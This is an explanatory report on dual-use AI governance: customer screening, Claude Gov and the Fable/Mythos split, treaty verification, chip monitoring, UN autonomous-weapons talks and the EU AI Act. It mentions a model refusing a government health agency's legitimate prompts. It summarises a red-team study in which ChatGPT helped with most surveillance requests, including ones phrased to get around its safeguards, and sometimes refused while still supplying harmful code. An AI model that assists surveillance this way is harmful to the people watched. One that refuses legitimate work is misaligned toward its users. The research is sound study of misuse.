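A cloud company can usually see who pays, how much storage and computing power the customer uses, where the data are and which services process them. It may also know a lot about a project if its engineers help to build it. But a large archive of audio files could hold intercepted calls or a broadcaster's recordings, and the bill would look much the same in either case. The company could tell which by listening to them, but hospitals and banks choose a cloud service partly because it promises not to inspect customers' files. Customers can also encrypt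 their files with keys the company does not have.

Microsoft acted on a breach that journalists had discovered, which suggests its own checks were not enough. Withdrawing the service also did not destroy the archive or stop the surveillance. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead.

Companies that run public chatbots can see much more, because each request reaches them as text. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts that used ChatGPT to debug a tool for monitoring social media. The users' sales material, also written with ChatGPT, described sending reports on human rights protests to the Chinese authorities. With Claude Gov, by contrast, Anthropic cannot see the risk scores that the system assigns to prompts, and the monitoring cannot block anything. The customers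 whose misuse could do the most damage, such as armies and intelligence agencies, are also the most likely to insist on such secrecy.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

A company can also sort customers before it gives them access. Anthropic's announcement of November 2026, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, describes two products that use the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

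The arrangement addresses the most difficult form of the dual-use problem. A bank's security team and a criminal may ask the same question about the same software flaw, and the correct answer is the same for both. If the model answers, it helps the criminal, but if it refuses, the bank may leave the flaw unfixed. The question alone contains too little information to decide whether to answer, so Anthropic looks at who is asking. This is similar to an end-user test in export control, except that a company runs it and applies it to Americans too.

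Claude Gov works on the same principle, and a 2025 incident shows the benefit. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. An agency that studies dangerous diseases has good reason to ask questions that a model should not answer for everyone. Anthropic worked with the agency and its suppliers to make the model usable for that work. Government lawyers later cited the refusals as evidence against Anthropic in the Pentagon case, though the CDC had not been using the version designed for government.

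Sorting customers also leads to errors. A small charity that defends its own network may be unable to prove that it deserves the less restricted model, while an approved company may employ someone who sells what the model finds, or may have its passwords stolen. The software company decides who counts as a legitimate researcher, and rejected applicants may have nobody to appeal to. Governments can override its decisions, as the US government did with its June 2026 letters on foreign access.

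Sorting also covers only the dangers the company has chosen to address. The difference between Fable and Mythos concerns cybersecurity and biology, so it does little about requests to match faces or rank people by their politics, which any customer might send to an ordinary model.

### How ChatGPT answered requests about surveillance

Hussain submitted 110 prompts about surveillance to ChatGPT's public website between March and May 2026, without logging in, to test what happens when an ordinary user makes such requests. The prompts covered seven subjects, including camera networks, the profiling of individuals, and software that infers private facts such as a person's health. Half asked for help in plain language, and the other half tried to get around the model's safeguards.

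A researcher read every answer and recorded whether it gave substantive help, mentioned legal or ethical concerns, or suggested an alternative that protected privacy. ChatGPT helped with 33 of the 55 plain requests (60%) and 40 of the 55 others (73%). It helped least often with disinformation and censorship (8 of 18) and most often with requests that combined several kinds of surveillance (11 of 12). The high rate for combined requests is surprising because a request for facial recognition linked to a social scoring system reveals more about its purpose than a request for facial recognition alone.

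These percentages do not measure how often ChatGPT helps with surveillance in general, because the prompts are not a random sample. The researchers developed them partly by trying them on ChatGPT and adjusting them. One person judged the answers, although two language models that repeated the task agreed with that person in 85% to 95% of cases. OpenAI does not disclose which version of the model its public website uses, so nobody can repeat the test exactly. The study did not compare the answers with what a user could find through a web search. Hussain argues that chatbots are dangerous mainly because they gather scattered information and adapt it to the user's situation, which would help an unskilled user more than an expert.

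The study's most useful point is about scoring, because safety tests often record only whether a model complied or refused. When one prompt asked for a system to monitor lorry drivers, ChatGPT described cameras that detect tiredness and phone use. A haulage company could use the system to prevent crashes, or to watch its staff all day. The answer counts as compliance in either case, so a compliance rate of 60% does not measure how many answers were harmful. A developer that tried to reduce the rate to zero would also block the haulage company, airports, shops and researchers who study surveillance.

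Refusals can also be misleading, because the rest of the answer may still help with the request. In four cases, ChatGPT declined the request but supplied code for a narrower version that could do harm. Two scoring programs that researchers commonly use rated all four answers as harmless or nearly harmless. In another case, ChatGPT refused to explain how to suppress political dissidents, then described how a government might identify protest organisers. That description might suit a history essay or a newspaper article, but the answer clearly should not be counted as a refusal.

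Hussain suggests asking instead whether an answer gives the user a meaningful advantage over what is available elsewhere. This test would treat a general account of facial recognition differently from a working program for a particular set of cameras. The advantage is much harder to measure, though, because somebody has to establish what the user could have done without the chatbot. The test also doesn't show whether the user is a haulage company or a secret police force, since legitimate and illegitimate customers equally want useful answers.

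### Whether companies should set limits for governments

The main objection to company limits on military use is that neither voters nor soldiers choose the executives who write usage policies, whereas voters can remove a president and Congress can cut a budget. The D.C. Circuit majority wrote that the President and the Secretary of War "must determine how best to balance the competing risks" (Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical software keeping control over lawful military uses.

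There is also the practical objection that commanders may not know what they are allowed to do with a military system if it contains software from ten suppliers with ten different policies. Lawfare considered the designation legally flawed, but found that the case of Claude raised some concerning questions about a supplier's reliability.

Defenders of company limits reply that "all lawful uses" protects people only as well as the law does, and that the law has gaps. US police generally need a warrant to demand a person's location history from a phone company, but government agencies have bought similar data from commercial brokers without one. Language models also weaken the limit that the expense of human readers used to set. Suppose that an analyst needs half an hour to write a profile of one person from purchased records. Profiling 330 million Americans would take about 87,000 years of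 full-time work:

330 million × 0.5 hours = 165 million hours

165 million hours / 1,900 hours a year ≈ 87,000 years

If a language model processes 5,000 tokens per profile at $1 per million tokens, the same job costs about $1.65 million. The agency would still have to buy the data, and many profiles would contain mistakes, but the law would not have to change.

A Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not ban these weapons, and the department can rewrite it.

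Anthropic's two bans are not equally easy to defend. The ban on autonomous warfare rested largely on a judgement about what Claude could do reliably. Manufacturers routinely make such judgements, for example when they state a crane's maximum load, and Anthropic probably knew more about Claude's failures than the Pentagon did. But this argument no longer applies once the model is reliable enough. The surveillance ban was more of a political judgement about how far the state should be able to watch its citizens. A company has no special expertise on that question, but it does not need any to decline to take part, just as a printer may decline to print a pamphlet.

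Declining to sell is also different from controlling a product after the sale. The Pentagon's complaint is stronger against a supplier that can technically stop the software, or that expects a phone call before an exception, than against one that states its terms in advance and can be replaced. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Notice & Comment, a law blog, observes that the Pentagon could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement channels. The designation went further by also preventing other contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

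Competition limits what one company's refusal can achieve. Once OpenAI, Google and xAI had accepted versions of the Pentagon's clause, Anthropic's refusal mainly affected which company's model the military would use. A refusal has more effect if the product is clearly better than its rivals or if several suppliers insist on the same terms. But an agreement among the leading suppliers to refuse the government would greatly strengthen the objection about unelected executives, and might break competition law.

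Congress could close the gap in surveillance law by making mass profiling from purchased data illegal. An "all lawful uses" clause would then exclude that practice for every supplier, including those that never asked for a limit.

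## Separating civilian from military software in treaties and AI law

An agreement between states to limit each other's weapons is worth little unless each side can verify that the other is complying, through inspections or through its own spies and satellites. Each may gain by cheating if the other doesn't notice. A company can stop selling to a customer it suspects of misuse, and either can go to court, but states have weaker remedies. They also have more to judge than an exporter following the Wassenaar lists, who has to assess what one buyer will do with one product. A treaty partner has to assess what a rival's armed forces and industry are doing, while the rival's officials may be trying to deceive it.

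### Distinguishability and integration

States have managed to limit some dual-use technologies but not others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) attribute much of the difference to two properties of the technology.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use. It depends on the technology's physical features, on whether soldiers and civilians develop and deploy it differently, and on how fast someone could convert one version into the other. A battleship of the 1920s had guns and armour that no merchant ship carried, so intelligence services could check compliance with the naval treaties without boarding ships. Factory machinery is harder to classify. After the First World War, Allied inspectors had to decide which machines in German factories were specifically for making weapons. Many could make either military or civilian goods,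 and one firm produced artillery under cover of railway work, so the inspectors had to keep returning without warning. Germany could not refuse these inspections because it had lost the war, but an undefeated state could.

A technology's integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use it. High integration makes inspections dangerous for the state being inspected. Inspectors checking that a drone factory makes no armed models could also learn the weak points of other military drones, trade secrets about power systems, and which factories to bomb in a war. Inspectors at a nuclear plant, by contrast, learn little about tanks or aircraft.

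Inspectors have to see more when a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and what they learn does more damage when the technology is also highly integrated. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" because an inspection thorough enough to catch cheating would reveal more than a state can accept.

### Twenty-nine historical cases

The political scientists Vaynman and Volpe tested this idea on 24 technologies that states have used as weapons, or to carry weapons, since the industrial revolution. Some technologies changed so much that they split those by period, which gave 29 cases. They used a codebook to rate every case high or low on each property, then looked at the treaties and failed negotiations.

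| Distinguishability | Integration | Cases | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 2: rockets after 1970, early spacecraft | Agreements with few verification problems |
| High | High | 16, including warships and aircraft | Many agreements, which relied on intelligence or on restricted inspections |
| Low | Low | 6, including nuclear and chemical technology | Intrusive inspections for nuclear and chemical technology, but no agreement on three others |
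| Low | High | 5: cyber weapons, drones after 2006, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology, spacecraft after 1970 | One agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system |

The technologies that moved from one row to another are the most informative. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a ballistic missile freeze. The Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force, so the Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s space rockets had become larger and flew from well-known sites, while the missiles stood in hardened silos. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two governments agreed to limit the missiles.

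Better spy satellites might also explain that success, but Vaynman and Volpe cite a declassified 1971 US intelligence estimate that attributed the clearer picture to differences between the rockets.

Civilian and military spacecraft became harder to tell apart over time. The 1967 treaty that banned nuclear weapons in orbit needed no inspections, because a bomb would have been hard to hide among the simple satellites of the time. Later spacecraft could dock with a satellite, either to repair it or to sabotage it. In talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked for the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The talks failed three times between 1978 and 1989. Hostility alone cannot explain the failure, because the same two governments accepted highly intrusive inspections for missiles in 1987.

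The overall pattern is weaker evidence than these histories because the same researchers defined the categories and assigned the ratings, and the dead zone contains only five cases. Some of the missing treaties also have other explanations. Russia repeatedly proposed treaties against cyber weapons at the UN, and the United States consistently opposed them, perhaps because it thought it had more to lose. Few governments have probably ever wanted a treaty limiting motor vehicles.

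### Where software and AI fall

Vaynman and Volpe did not rate software in general, because it is not itself a weapon. Their closest cases are cyber weapons and modern drones, both in the dead zone. They also quickly rated semiconductors, satellite navigation and high-performance computers, and found military and civilian uses of all three hard to distinguish and highly integrated. They left these three out of the main study because states had little reason to limit them, so counting the absence of treaties as evidence would have made the theory look stronger than it was.

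They expect military AI to fall in the dead zone too, and the vehicle detector from earlier sections shows why. An army and a rescue service can build such a detector with the same tools and fly it on the same model of drone. The labels on its training pictures might reveal a military purpose, but a state could keep those pictures in another building. A technician can convert the rescue version just by loading a new file, so a drone that inspectors approved in the morning could be used to detect tanks by the afternoon.

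Disclosure is also riskier with software, because an inspector who gets a copy of the source code or model weights has acquired the technology. The owner could instead let inspectors test the program on a computer the owner controls, but the inspectors would then have to trust that the army uses the same version.

Some programs are easier to recognise, such as aiming software for one particular missile, whose purpose is obvious to any engineer who can read it. That helps little with verification, though, because a state will not show such code to a rival.

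Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states limit behaviour instead of capabilities. For example, two states could agree not to attack the control systems of each other's power stations, which wouldn't require them to read each other's code. But a victim can respond only after the damage, and after a cyberattack it would first have to establish who was responsible.

### Checking chips and data centres

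The equipment that runs the software is easier to find than the software itself. A three-month training run of 10²⁶ operations needs 32,000 chips, which draw about 45 megawatts at roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling. A foreign government could probably spot a building with that much power and cooling equipment from a satellite, but the images would not show whether the model inside was for civilian or military use.

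In *Part III* of a series on hardware checks, Aarne and Petrie (2025) examine giving each AI chip a second, tamper-protected processor. This processor would monitor the chip's work and confirm particular claims about it, such as that no training run exceeded an agreed size. The rival state would receive the confirmation without seeing the code or data. If this worked, it would ease the conflict between detecting violations and protecting secrets. The processor could also block forbidden work.

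Rivals would first have to trust the processor. They could design it together and justify every choice to each other, or each bloc could supply its own processor and the device would lock if the two disagreed. International staff would watch the factories and take random devices apart. If they tested one device in 1,000, the chance of picking at least one of *n* sabotaged devices would be:

chance = 1 − 0.999ⁿ

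The chance of getting caught is 63% with 1,000 sabotaged devices and 99% with 5,000, so a state that wanted to train a large model on sabotaged chips would probably be caught. The chance is only 0.1% with a single device, and Aarne and Petrie think one device may be enough to steal a finished model.

States would also need a register of chip factories, AI chips and data centres, and some way to account for powerful chips that lack the extra processor. Intelligence agencies would have to look for secret stocks of chips, because a government could pretend to lose some and move them to a hidden data centre. If the extra processors only report, the owner of the hidden chips can stop the reports. Processors that enforce rules should block forbidden work wherever the chips are, unless somebody defeats the protection.

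Aarne and Petrie accept that small amounts of computing power would go unregistered, because they are mainly concerned with the most powerful models. But a small amount is enough for many weapons. For example, a single AI chip could train the vehicle detector in about seven hours.

Checks on the weapons themselves would be even harder. States might want proof that each other's drones need human approval before they attack, but a drone's owner could stop reporting at any moment, or replace the chip when a war begins. A chip in a civilian drone also could not easily detect a change of use. Aarne and Petrie note that it can hardly determine whether it is controlling a drone at all, let alone whether the drone is dropping packages or bombs. They call the idea of building such guarantees into military systems "quite speculative".

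Foreign observers could watch weapons tests instead, but a drone that waits for its operator's approval may fly exactly like one that chooses its own target. Even if the observers could confirm that the drone waited for approval, the army could remove that requirement with a software update after they left.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

The role of the human operator is also central to the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). States hold these talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to its chair's remarks in a UN transcript. The report sets out elements for a possible agreement and describes the weapons the agreement would cover.

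*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk! by the international lawyer Aurel Sari, analyses that description, which covers weapons and technological components "operating together" that can find, choose and attack a target with fatal results, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". US policy takes a similar approach. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, its definitions depend mainly on the operator's role, not on how sophisticated the technology is.

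This approach avoids classifying code as civilian or military. The description covers a detector when it is part of a weapon that can choose and attack people by itself, but not when the same detector is used to find hikers. However, it is difficult to decide which components belong to the weapon. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), referred to a "functionally integrated combination". Sari explains that this wording suggested a component counted only if the weapon needed it to operate. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not count, because the battery can fire without it.

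The chair said the new wording means the same as the old, but Sari doubts it. In a military network, one sensor may find a target today and another tomorrow, so the parts of the "weapon" keep changing. On a broad reading, a commercial image-analysis service that feeds the network could become part of a weapon system, and might then need the legal review that an additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires for new weapons.

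The description also depends on what a system is capable of doing. This could close one loophole, since a drone with an optional approval step is arguably capable of attacking without approval even if its army never switches the step off. But it could also cover a lot of existing equipment. States disagreed about how broad the description should be. In another UN transcript, one delegation wanted it "broader rather than too narrow" and mentioned concerns about excluding fire-and-forget weapons, which need no further guidance from an operator after launch.

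Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged the September report incomplete but sufficient to start treaty negotiations. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the convention's review conference did not start them because its 128 member states decide by consensus, and the United States, Russia and other military powers opposed a mandate for a binding treaty. On 21 November the conference instead gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument. States will decide afterwards whether it should be binding.

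The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign coalition, counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The conference's Swiss president called the compromise a "significant step forward", but the ICRC (2026), the Red Cross organisation that promotes the laws of war, regretted that it gave no clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. The experts can now work on a text, which is some progress, but the states that blocked a treaty mandate in 2026 will be able to block a binding text in 2028.

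### The EU AI Act's military exclusion

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to their risks, but Article 2 excludes systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies regardless of who sells or uses the system, so it covers a private contractor working for an army as well as the army itself.

The Act's preamble explains what happens when purposes mix or change. A program that identifies people by their faces from a distance shows the effect:

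| Situation | Does the AI Act apply? |
|---|---|
| A company sells the program only to armies | No |
| It sells the same program to an army and a police force | Yes, so the company must make the program comply, but the army's use remains outside the Act |
| An intelligence service adapts a program sold to police and uses it for national security | Not to that use |
| Police borrow an army's program for an ordinary criminal investigation | Yes, even if the loan is temporary, and the police must make sure that the program complies |

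The second situation gives companies a reason to split their products. The Act classes most such identification programs as high-risk, so their makers must manage risks, keep technical records and provide for human oversight. A company could avoid these duties for a separate version developed for armies, even if most of the code were the same.

The loan to the police may be the hardest to handle in practice. The army's supplier never had to write the records that the Act demands, and it may treat the training data as secret. A police force would struggle to produce those records by itself. Officials would also have to learn of the loan before they could enforce the Act.

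Digital rights groups such as Access Now have criticised the exclusion as a loophole, mainly because of domestic surveillance. The Act lets police use live facial recognition in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapped person or preventing a terrorist attack, and normally only with prior approval from a judge or an independent authority. Those limits do not apply if an intelligence service uses it in the same places for national security reasons. The Act does not define national security, and counter-terrorism often involves both police and intelligence work, so a government has some choice about whether to classify an operation as policing or national security.

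Critics can also point to 2020 rulings on laws that made telecoms companies keep customers' data or hand it over. The EU's Court of Justice held that governments cannot escape EU law just by invoking national security. The Act instead broadens the national security exception to cover private companies' work, so a court might read the exclusion narrowly.

The main defence of excluding military and national security systems from the EU's AI Act is that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states, so the EU has little power to regulate it. A practical argument is that the Act requires companies to open their records to civilian regulators, which would be a problem for secret weapons. Excluded systems also remain subject to national law and the European Convention on Human Rights.

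For military AI, the preamble adds that international law is the more appropriate framework for the use of lethal force. That argument is weaker because the talks in Geneva have not produced specific rules. It also does not apply to an intelligence service that watches its own citizens in peacetime, when the laws of war are not in force. For such surveillance, the defence of the exclusion rests almost entirely on the division of powers between the EU and its members, and people's protection depends on their own country's law.
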